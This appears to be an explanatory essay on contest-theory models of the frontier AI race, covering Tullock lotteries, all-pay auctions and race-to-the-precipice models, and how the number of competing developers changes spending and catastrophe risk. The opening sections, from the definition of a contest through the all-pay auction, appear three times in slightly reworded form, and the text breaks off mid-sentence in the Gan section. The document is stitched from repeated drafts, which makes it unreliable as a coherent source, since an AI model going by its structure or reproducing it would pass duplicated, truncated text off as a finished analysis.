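# Counting the contestants in the frontier AI race

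## What is a contest model, and where does the number of contestants enter?

The frontier AI race is the competition among a small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese companies, to build the most capable AI models. Economists who study it usually treat it as a contest, in which rivals spend money, staff time and computing power to win a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Every such model includes the number of rivals, n, which somebody has to choose. The model's conclusions about spending, speed and risk can change with n.

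Counts of the contestants in the frontier AI race differed in the autumn of 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled a race among three labs, a number taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the computing power of five developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Five of those six are also in Epoch AI's dataset, and the sixth, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. None of the three counts includes a Chinese developer.

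Each of these counts suited its purpose. Gan needed a small industry for a calculation, Epoch AI started with the largest American developers, and the White House was collecting signatures. But a reader who takes one of these figures out of context and puts it into a formula may get a badly wrong answer, or may get the right one only because the count makes no difference in that formula.

### The parts of a contest

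The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as any situation in which several agents compete for a prize by spending effort or resources. Elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying and patent races are all examples. The idea entered economics through Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that economists had underestimated the harm monopolies do, because firms spend much of the monopoly profit competing for it.

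*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, describes a contest as a set of contestants competing for a prize. Each contestant chooses an effort, meaning whatever it spends to win, which for AI is mostly computing power, staff and money. The prize, V, is what winning is worth beyond what the losers get anyway. If the leading developer would earn $150 billion and each of the others $50 billion, V is $100 billion. A contest success function turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning, and a cost function gives the cost of effort. The set of contestants has to be specified before anything can be computed.

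The prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a list of efforts such that no contestant could do better by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs. Behaviour settles there even if the contestants would all prefer another outcome. In most of the models below, if all the contestants halved their spending, their chances of winning would stay the same and they would keep the savings, but none of them can bring this about alone.

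### The lottery contest

In Tullock's simplest model, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if every dollar bought one lottery ticket. Deriving the equilibrium takes a few lines.

Suppose a contestant spends x and its rivals together spend R. Its chance of winning is x/(x + R), so it expects to gain V·x/(x + R) − x. One more dollar raises the chance by R/(x + R)². The contestant keeps adding dollars as long as the extra chance is worth more than a dollar, and stops where

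V·R/(x + R)² = 1.

Now let there be n equal contestants. In equilibrium they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x + R = nx. Substituting gives

x = (n − 1)V/n² for each contestant, and (n − 1)V/n for all of them together.

With two contestants and a prize of $100 billion, the formula has each spend $25 billion, which gives each an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $25 billion. If one raises its spending to $30 billion while the other stays at $25 billion, its chance rises to 54.5% but its expected profit falls to $24.5 billion. If it cuts its spending to $20 billion instead, its chance falls to 44.4% and its expected profit to $24.4 billion. It therefore does better by staying at $25 billion.

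The outlay share is total spending divided by the value of the prize. It is 50% for two contestants, 67% for three, 80% for five and 83% for six, and it approaches 100% as n grows. Each contestant spends less as n grows, from 25% of the prize with two contestants to 14% with six, because with more rivals each dollar adds less to the chance of winning. Corchón proves that individual effort also falls in a much wider class of contests than the lottery.

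The outlay share is most sensitive to n when n is small. Adding one contestant to a field of n raises it by 1/(n(n + 1)). Going from two contestants to three therefore adds about 17 percentage points, the same as going from three to six, while going from five to six adds only about three. In a lottery contest, whether the race has two contestants or three therefore matters much more than whether Nvidia belongs on the list.

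In another version of the model, n is a result instead of an input. Each contestant in the lottery expects a profit of V/n². If outsiders can join freely, and could earn some fixed amount by doing something else, they keep joining until V/n² drops to that amount. With a prize of $100 billion and an alternative worth $4 billion, entry stops at five contestants. Doubling the prize would bring in about two more. The number of contestants today therefore depends partly on how much developers think winning is worth, and it will change as their estimates change.

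### The all-pay auction

In a variant of this model, the highest effort wins for certain, and everyone still pays. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) analyses this case for firms lobbying for monopoly rights and similar favours.

This contest has no equilibrium in which every contestant spends a fixed amount. If two contestants spend the same, either can add a dollar and take the whole prize. If one spends less, it loses its money and would do better to spend nothing. The other would then cut its own spending to almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to compete again. In the symmetric equilibrium, each contestant instead draws its spending at random, and the chance that it spends x or less is (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), where V is the value of the prize and n is the number of contestants.

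A contestant who spends x wins only if all n − 1 rivals spend less. Under this formula, the chance of that is (x/V)^(1/(n−1)) raised to the power n − 1, which is x/V. Its expected winnings are therefore V·x/V = x, the same as its spending. Because its expected profit is zero whatever it spends between zero and V, it is willing to randomise. The contestants together expect to break even and one of them collects V, so their expected total spending is V for any n of two or more.

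With one contestant, there is no race and next to no spending. With two or more, average total spending doesn't depend on the number of contestants. Hillman and Samet show that this also holds in other equilibria, where only some contestants spend anything, and that as long as at least two do, their total spending equals the value of the prize on average.

| Contestants | Lottery: each spends | Lottery: total | All-pay auction: each spends on average | All-pay auction: total on average |
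|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of V | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 6 | 14% | 83% | 17% | 100% |

So going from three labs to six signatories raises total spending by 17 percentage points of the prize in the lottery and leaves it unchanged in the auction. But someone worried about how hard the leader pushes would look at the largest single effort, which falls slightly as more contestants join the auction. Under Hillman and Samet's distribution, it averages 67% of the prize with two contestants, 60% with three and 55% with six.

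## What is a contest model, and where does the number of contestants enter?

The frontier AI race is the competition among a small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese companies, to build the most capable AI models. Economists often model it as a contest, in which rivals spend money, staff time and computing power to win a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Every such model includes the number of rivals, n. Its conclusions about spending, speed and risk can change with n, so the modeler has to decide how many rivals to count.

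In the autumn of 2026, people counted the contestants differently. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled the race with three labs, a number taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the computing power of five developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Five of those six are also in Epoch AI's dataset, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. None of the three counts includes a Chinese developer.

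None of these counts is wrong. Gan needed a small industry for a calculation, Epoch AI started with the largest American developers, and the White House was collecting signatures. But a reader who takes one of these figures out of context and puts it into a formula may get a badly wrong answer, or may get the right one by luck, because the count makes no difference in some formulas.

### The parts of a contest

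The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as any situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly actions. Elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying and patent races are all examples. Much of the economics of contests goes back to Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that economists had underestimated the harm monopolies do, because firms spend most of the monopoly profit competing for it.

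Corchón's survey of the field, *The theory of contests*, describes the parts of a contest model. Each member of a set of contestants chooses an effort, meaning whatever it spends to win. For AI, that is mostly computing power, staff and money. The prize, V, is the difference between what the winner gets and what each loser gets. If the leading developer would earn $150 billion and everyone else $50 billion, V is $100 billion. A contest success function turns everybody's efforts into chances of winning, and a cost function sets what effort costs. The set of contestants has to be specified first, because nothing can be computed without it.

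The prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a list of efforts such that no contestant could do better by changing only its own effort. In the two models below, if all the contestants halved their spending, their chances of winning would stay the same and they would keep the savings, but no contestant can bring this about alone.

### The lottery contest

In Tullock's simplest model, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if every dollar bought one ticket in a lottery. The equilibrium can be derived in a few lines.

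Suppose a contestant spends x and its rivals together spend R. Its chance of winning is x/(x + R), so it expects to gain V·x/(x + R) − x. One more dollar raises the chance by R/(x + R)². The contestant keeps adding dollars as long as the extra chance is worth more than a dollar, and stops where

V·R/(x + R)² = 1.

Now let there be n equal contestants. In equilibrium they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x + R = nx. Substituting gives

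x = (n − 1)V/n² for each contestant, and (n − 1)V/n for all of them together.

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of $100 billion. By the formula, each spends $25 billion and has an even chance of winning, for an expected profit of $25 billion. Neither can gain by changing its spending while the other stays at $25 billion. If one raises its spending to $30 billion, its chance of winning rises to 54.5% but its expected profit falls to $24.5 billion. If it cuts its spending to $20 billion, its chance falls to 44.4% and its expected profit to $24.4 billion.

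The outlay share is total spending divided by the value of the prize. It is 50% for two contestants, 67% for three, 80% for five and 83% for six, and it approaches 100% as n grows. Each contestant's spending falls from 25% of the prize with two contestants to 14% with six, because each extra rival reduces how much a dollar adds to the chance of winning. Corchón proves that individual spending also falls in a wider class of contests than the lottery.

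The outlay share is most sensitive to n when n is small. Adding one contestant to a field of n raises it by 1/(n(n + 1)). Going from two contestants to three therefore adds about 17 percentage points, as much as going from three to six. Going from five to six adds about three. In a lottery contest, it therefore matters much more whether the race has two contestants or three than whether Nvidia belongs on the list.

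In another version of the model, n is a result instead of an input. Each contestant in the lottery expects a profit of V/n². If outsiders can join freely and could earn a fixed amount elsewhere, they keep joining until V/n² drops to that amount. With a prize of $100 billion and an alternative worth $4 billion, entry stops at five contestants. Doubling the prize would bring in two more. The number of contestants today therefore depends partly on how much developers think winning is worth, and it will change when their estimates do.

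### The all-pay auction

Changing one rule gives another contest model, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everyone still pays for their effort. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) analyses this case for firms lobbying over monopoly rights and similar favours.

Fixed amounts of spending cannot be an equilibrium here. If two contestants spend the same, either can add a dollar and take the whole prize. If one spends less, it loses and would do better to spend nothing. The other should then cut its spending to almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to compete again. In the symmetric equilibrium, each contestant therefore draws its spending at random, and the chance that it spends x or less is (x/V)^(1/(n−1)).

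A contestant who spends x wins only if all n − 1 rivals spend less. The probability of that is the formula raised to the power n − 1, which is x/V. The contestant therefore expects to win V·x/V = x, the same amount it spends, so its expected profit is zero for any x between 0 and V. This is why it is willing to randomise. Since the contestants together expect to break even and one of them collects V, their total spending must average V. This holds for any n of two or more.

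With one contestant, there is no race and next to no spending. With two or more, the number of contestants does not affect average total spending. This holds even in the other equilibria Hillman and Samet describe, where only some potential contestants spend anything. As long as at least two do, their combined spending equals the whole prize on average.

| Contestants | Lottery: each spends | Lottery: total | All-pay auction: each spends on average | All-pay auction: total on average |
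|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of V | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 6 | 14% | 83% | 17% | 100% |

Going from three labs to six signatories therefore raises total spending by 17% of the prize in the lottery and leaves it unchanged in the auction. For someone worried about how hard the leader pushes, the relevant measure is the largest single effort. In the auction, under Hillman and Samet's distribution, the average largest effort falls from 67% of the prize with two contestants to 60% with three and 55% with six.

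The lottery and the auction lie on one scale. Tullock's general contest raises each effort to a power before taking shares, and the higher the power, the more a small lead in effort increases a contestant's share. A power of one gives the lottery. At a power of 1.5, two contestants together spend 75% of the prize and three spend all of it. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), contestants spend the whole prize in every Tullock contest with a power of two or more, just as they do in the auction. How much n matters for AI therefore depends on whether a developer slightly ahead takes nearly the whole market or whether luck and customer habit leave the others a real chance.

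Both results depend on assumptions that fit AI imperfectly. Hillman and Samet assume that contestants do not mind risk and that any outlay, however small, buys a place in the race. Total spending falls below the prize if contestants dislike risk or if there is a minimum outlay, and in the second case the shortfall grows with n. With a minimum of a tenth of the prize, expected spending is 99% of the prize for two contestants, 97% for three and 94% for six. Training a frontier model requires a very large minimum outlay, so in an auction-like race extra contestants could lower total spending a little. For the lottery, Dickson et al. note that people in laboratory contests routinely spend more than the equilibrium amount. They attribute this to the small stakes, and the same reasoning predicts spending below the equilibrium when the stakes are large. I would not apply the laboratory figures to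 a race worth billions.

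## What is a contest model, and where does the number of contestants enter?

The frontier AI race is the competition among a small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese companies, to build the most capable AI models. Economists who study it often model it as a contest, in which rivals spend money, staff time and computing power to win something and the losers do not get their spending back. Every contest model includes the number of rivals, n. Its conclusions about spending, speed and risk can change with n, so anyone using the model has to decide how many rivals to count.

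In autumn 2026, counts of the contestants differed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race with three labs, a number taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of five developers. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Five of them are also in Epoch AI's dataset, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. None of the three counts includes a Chinese developer.

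Each of these counts suited its purpose. Gan needed a small industry for a calculation, Epoch AI started with the largest American developers, and the White House was collecting signatures. But a reader who puts one of the figures into a formula without regard to that purpose may get a badly wrong answer, or the right one by luck, because in some formulas the count makes no difference.

### The parts of a contest

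The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as any situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly actions. Examples include elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying and patent races. Much of the economics of contests goes back to Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that economists had underestimated the harm monopolies do, because firms spend most of the monopoly profit competing for it.

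In *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, Corchón describes a contest as a set of contestants who each choose how much effort to put into winning a prize. Effort means whatever a contestant spends to win, which for AI is mostly computing power, staff and money. The prize, V, is what winning is worth beyond what the losers get anyway. If the leading developer would earn $150 billion and every other developer $50 billion, V is $100 billion. A contest success function turns everybody's efforts into chances of winning, and a cost function sets what effort costs. The set of contestants must be specified before anything can be computed.

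The prediction is a Nash equilibrium, which is a list of efforts such that no contestant could do better by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs. This outcome can still be worse for every contestant than another one. In the two models below, if all of them halved their spending, their chances of winning would stay the same and they would keep the savings, but no contestant can bring this about alone.

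### The lottery contest

In Tullock's simplest model, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if every dollar bought one lottery ticket. The equilibrium can be derived in a few lines.

Suppose a contestant spends x and its rivals together spend R. Its chance of winning is x/(x + R), so it expects to gain V·x/(x + R) − x. One more dollar raises the chance by R/(x + R)². The contestant keeps adding dollars as long as the extra chance is worth more than a dollar, and stops where

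V·R/(x + R)² = 1.

Now let there be n equal contestants. In equilibrium they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x + R = nx. Substituting gives

x = (n − 1)V/n² for each contestant, and (n − 1)V/n for all of them together.

If two contestants compete for a prize of $100 billion, the formula has each spend $25 billion, with an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $25 billion. Neither can gain by changing its spending while the other stays at $25 billion. If one raises its spending to $30 billion, its chance of winning rises to 54.5%, but its expected profit falls to $24.5 billion. If it spends only $20 billion, its chance falls to 44.4% and its expected profit to $24.4 billion.

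The outlay share is total spending divided by the value of the prize. It is 50% for two contestants, 67% for three, 80% for five and 83% for six, and it approaches 100% as n grows. Each contestant's spending falls from 25% of the prize with two contestants to 14% with six, because each extra rival reduces how much a dollar adds to a contestant's chance of winning. Corchón proves that this fall in individual spending also occurs in a wider class of contests than the lottery.

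The outlay share is most sensitive to n when n is small. Adding one contestant to a field of n raises the share by 1/(n(n + 1)). Going from two contestants to three therefore adds 17 percentage points, as much as going from three to six, while going from five to six adds about three points. In a lottery contest, whether the race has two contestants or three matters much more than whether Nvidia belongs on the list.

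In another version of the model, n is a result instead of an input. Each contestant in the lottery expects a profit of V/n². If outsiders can join freely and could earn a fixed amount doing something else, they keep joining until V/n² falls to that amount. With a prize of $100 billion and an alternative worth $4 billion, entry stops at five contestants. Doubling the prize would bring in two more. The number of contestants today then partly reflects how much developers think winning is worth, and it will change when their opinion changes.

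### The all-pay auction

In a variant with one rule changed, the contestant who makes the most effort wins for certain, and everyone still pays. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, analysed this case for lobbyists competing over monopoly rights and similar favours.

Fixed amounts cannot be an equilibrium here. If two contestants spend the same, either can add a dollar and take the whole prize. If one spends less, it loses its money and would do better to spend nothing. The other should then cut its spending to almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to compete again. In the symmetric equilibrium, each contestant therefore draws its spending at random. With n contestants and a prize worth V, the chance that a contestant spends x or less is (x/V)^(1/(n−1)).

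A contestant that spends x wins only if all n − 1 rivals spend less. The chance of that is the formula above raised to the power n − 1, which is x/V. The contestant therefore expects to win V·x/V = x, which equals its spending. Its expected profit is zero whatever it spends between nothing and V, so it is willing to randomise. Since the contestants all expect to break even and one of them collects V, their total spending must average V for any n of two or more.

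With one contestant, there is no race and next to no spending. Once there are at least two, the number of contestants doesn't affect average total spending. This is true even if some potential contestants spend nothing. Hillman and Samet describe other equilibria in which only some contestants spend anything, and as long as at least two do, their total spending equals the value of the prize on average.

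| Contestants | Lottery: each spends | Lottery: total | All-pay auction: each spends on average | All-pay auction: total on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of V | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 6 | 14% | 83% | 17% | 100% |

So counting six signatories instead of three labs raises total spending by 17 percentage points of the prize in the lottery and leaves it unchanged in the auction. For someone worried about how hard the leader pushes, the largest single effort matters more. In the auction it falls slightly as contestants are added, averaging 67% of the prize with two contestants, 60% with three and 55% with six under Hillman and Samet's distribution.

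The lottery and the auction are points on one scale. Tullock's general contest raises each contestant's effort to a power before calculating shares, and the higher the power, the more a small lead in effort increases a contestant's share. A power of one gives the lottery. At 1.5, two contestants together spend 75% of the prize's value, and three spend all of it. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), contestants spend the prize's full value in every Tullock contest with a power of two or more, as they do in the auction. How much the number of contestants matters for AI therefore depends on whether a developer slightly ahead takes nearly everything or whether luck and customer habit leave the others a real chance.

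Both results depend on assumptions that fit AI imperfectly. Hillman and Samet's main result assumes that contestants do not mind risk and that anyone can enter with any outlay. Total spending falls below the prize if contestants dislike risk or if there is a minimum outlay, and the shortfall from a minimum outlay grows with n. With a minimum of a tenth of the prize, expected spending is 99% of V for two contestants, 97% for three and 94% for six. Training a frontier model requires a large minimum outlay, so in an auction-like race extra contestants could slightly reduce total spending. For the lottery, Dickson et al. note that people in laboratory contests routinely spend more than the equilibrium amount. They attribute this to the small stakes, and the same reasoning predicts underspending when the stakes are large, so the laboratory results are a poor guide to a race worth billions.

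### Who is at the frontier

To put a number on n for AI, someone has to say which developers are in the race, and that takes a little vocabulary.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In practice the term covers only released models, because developers keep some private. One measure of how close a developer is to the frontier is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train its model. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, a scale that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and only a few at 10^25 or above, then the leading edge. Another 86 might have passed 10^23, but their developers had not published enough detail to tell. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, as Rahman and colleagues assumed, any fixed threshold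 soon stops identifying frontier models. Training compute differs from computing capacity, the stock of chips a developer has, which Epoch AI estimated for its five developers.

A capability index measures results instead. Evaluators run many models through a set of tests and combine each model's scores into one number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* reports that, on the firm Artificial Analysis's index, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 53.9. Moonshot therefore had a better model than Nvidia by this measure, although only Nvidia was on the White House list. Evaluators can score old models as well as new ones, so they can also convert a gap in points into a lag in months. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model on an index of cyber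 skills matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

Open weights means that the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download it, run it and build on it. Of Rahman and colleagues' 81 models, 38 were downloadable, and most of those used far less training compute than the largest. Distillation means training a model partly on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can give the developer's model some of the stronger model's skill without the developer paying for the research behind it.

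These terms divide the problem of choosing n into separate questions, the first of which is what counts as a contestant. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, a lab inside Google, and counts only the computing power the lab itself uses, whereas the accord names Google. A government adviser might say that the contestants are the United States and China, in which case n is two and the lottery's outlay share is 50%, however many labs there are.

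The count also depends on how near the front a developer must be. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an organisation at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. In principle that includes developers with fewer resources that are still globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese labs. Epoch AI's dataset leaves them out for now because its researchers know the American industry better. The figure of five counts the largest American users of computing power, and a count by capability would be higher.

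The last problem is that the lottery formula does not fit developers who depend on others' work. In x/(x + R), rivals' spending R only lowers a developer's chance of winning. But when a company distils a rival's model, or starts from weights a rival has published, part of R also improves its own model for free, so its own spending x understates how strong it is.

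## How much do models of the AI race depend on the number?

The lottery and the all-pay auction show how much contestants spend on a race. People who model the race to build advanced AI mostly worry that a developer in a hurry will cause a disaster, so most of their models also produce a probability of disaster. Going from two contestants to five raises that probability in some models, lowers it in others, and leaves it unchanged in one, where the extra contestants never enter. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what a contestant brings to the race, and these assumptions are easy to miss in the formulas.

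### Teams that cut safety to get ahead

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so a team can make up for low capability by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losing teams' safety levels.

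Besides n, the race has two settings. The capability range, μ, measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which equals the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, and a quarter of it if μ is 4. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

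Suppose no team knows any capability, not even its own, and all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning in a rival's place is worth s·e to it, so the cut brings in ε·s·e/μ. The cut also makes its own AI more likely to fail by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting where gain and cost are equal, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore

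1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and zero otherwise.

The number of teams affects how much a team risks by cutting safety, but not how much it gains. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from its own carelessness.

If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is

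1 − μ·n/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)·μ^n) if μ is above it.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and it cuts safety only as far as it must to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the average lead over the runner-up is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams lowers the leader's average safety level. For μ up to e, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

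With enmity and μ both at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% | 86% |

The no-information column happens to match the outlay shares of the lottery contest, since 1 − 1/n equals (n − 1)/n, but the match disappears at other settings. With μ at 3 and enmity still at 1, two or three uninformed teams take full precautions and there is no danger, but with five teams the chance of disaster is 40%. When there are fewer than μ/e teams, their number makes no difference.

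In the same formula, n and e appear only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. Calculating the danger from a race between five labs therefore also requires knowing how much each lab would hate to see another one win.

When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if skill matters enough. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. At the same enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ exceeds about 3.8, by which point the chance of disaster is already down to about 5%. At μ = 2, it is 19% for two teams and 44% for five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that splitting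 them up would help only in very specific situations.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) supports the pessimistic side. It simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When two developers race for a prize that is close at hand, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, a setback risk between 33% and 78% lets unsafe conduct spread even though everyone would be better off if all were safe. With more developers in each race, the upper end of that range rises until there is no level of risk at which safe conduct wins by itself. This happens because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who cuts corners, and that developer wins.

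### A race that only the strongest enter

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Naudé and Dimitri asked who would join a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any kind of problem a human can. In their model, n is the number of teams that might join, and the number that do is calculated rather than assumed.

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a team that puts in effort x wins with probability a·x/(b + X), where X is the total effort of all the teams. Here a is the best chance the team could have with its technology, and b is the difficulty of the research, which means that even a team without rivals can fail. Winning is worth 1, and each unit of effort costs c. They assume that a team wants the highest possible chance of winning, provided that it does not expect to lose money. The team at least breaks even if a·x/(b + X) is at least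 c·x, or equivalently if X is no larger than a/c − b. They call a/c − b the team's competition coefficient.

Each team therefore wants to spend until the total in the race reaches its own coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient pushes the total beyond the point where anyone else can break even, so the others stay out. For example, suppose two teams both have b = 0.1 and c = 1, but a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker, which makes their coefficients 0.7 and 0.5. The stronger team spends 0.7 and the weaker spends nothing. Adding ten more teams like the weaker one would not change the total. A team with the same coefficient as the leader could spend too, but the two would still spend 0.7 between them.

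This changes if the leader wants profit. With the same numbers and no rival, a profit-maximising leader would spend only 0.18, little enough for the weaker team to enter and break even. In the equilibrium, the leader spends 0.15 and the weaker team 0.35. The race now has two contestants instead of one, but total spending has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, and the chance that anybody builds AGI has fallen from 70% to 55%. The paper's overview states the effect of the leader's goal the other way round, but the formal result is clear. An observer who sees a second lab join cannot conclude that the race has intensified, since the lab may have joined because the leader was spending less.

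Naudé and Dimitri put the number of serious contenders in 2018 at "half a dozen or so". They based this on American patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated, and on the growing research of the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba. The formula gives one team, unless several are exactly tied or the leader cares about profit, so their guess comes from observing the industry rather than from the model.

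They find the small number reassuring because more teams make AI harder to control. But their own model doesn't include disaster, and they take this point from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model six teams is not a small number. With uninformed teams and the settings in the table, the risk of disaster is already 83% with six teams, and a hundred teams would raise it only to 99%.

A government could also change the number of teams. Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing AI, which would reduce the payoff from winning and so lower every team's coefficient. Any team whose coefficient falls to zero drops out. They also recommend second prizes for useful results short of AGI. These would raise the coefficients, so teams would invest more, which Naudé and Dimitri hope would improve the quality of the research. They acknowledge the drawback that AGI would become more likely.

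### One pool of resources, more firms

In Armstrong's model, each team has its own capability, as if adding a team also added talent and chips. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead hold the industry's resources fixed and ask what happens when more firms share them. If an industry has 600,000 chips, three firms get 200,000 each and six get 100,000 each.

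Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda call doom. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, according to a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where they work. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The industry's total resources stay the same, so all of the added danger comes from this shift.

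The model also has a critical market size, below which each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. With more firms than that, AGI is so risky that its expected value to them is negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the same cutoff, because firms spend part of the increase on precautions, but more dangerous if the number is above it. A regulator therefore needs to know the number of firms to tell whether limiting computing power would help. With three firms and a cutoff of four, the limit would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. If the regulator had overlooked two other firms, the same limit would make AGI safer. Dziuda suggests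 limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

The effect of adding a contestant also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some environments, because it offers a safer route to AGI and gives private firms a reason to slow down. Counting the project as another ordinary firm would give the wrong answer even about the direction of the change.

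### Why two can be the worst number

A year earlier, one of the same authors had reached the opposite conclusion about entry. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) modeled developers who choose how tightly to restrict their AI. Fewer restrictions make the AI more competitive, but if any developer exceeds a critical level of freedom, which nobody knows in advance, everybody suffers a catastrophe. The critical level is the same for all developers, so whether the catastrophe happens depends only on the least careful one.

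That developer's gain from loosening its restrictions slightly is proportional to (n − 1)/n². The same expression gives each contestant's spending in the lottery contest, which also falls as rivals join, although total spending still rises. Polborn's model has no corresponding total. Each developer takes less risk when it has more rivals, and because they all settle on the same level, the risk to everyone falls.

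In Polborn's worked example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. A single developer would have no reason to take any risk, so the danger begins with the second developer, and it falls somewhat as more join. If a lead brings a moderate advantage (the contest raises each developer's strength to the power of three), his formula gives a catastrophe probability of 6.7% for two developers, 6.1% for three and 4.5% for five. If a lead is nearly decisive (a power of 30), the probability is 42% for two and 32% for five.

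The result holds if even the most eager developer values winning no more than it fears catastrophe. It also describes the best equilibrium, and there is always another in which nobody restricts anything. Most important for counting, the most eager developer sets the level of risk for all, so an extra contestant reduces the danger only if it is no keener to win than those already racing. If the third entrant values winning twice as much as the other two, the probability rises from 6.7% to 11% instead of falling to 6.1%.

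### Labs that each run their own frontier

Gan models the race during what forecasters call takeoff, the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a lab that hurries knows less about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

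A month of delay is worth having if it removes enough danger. Gan calls the hazard it removes the value of a month, and a racing lab slows down only while this value is above a hurdle of

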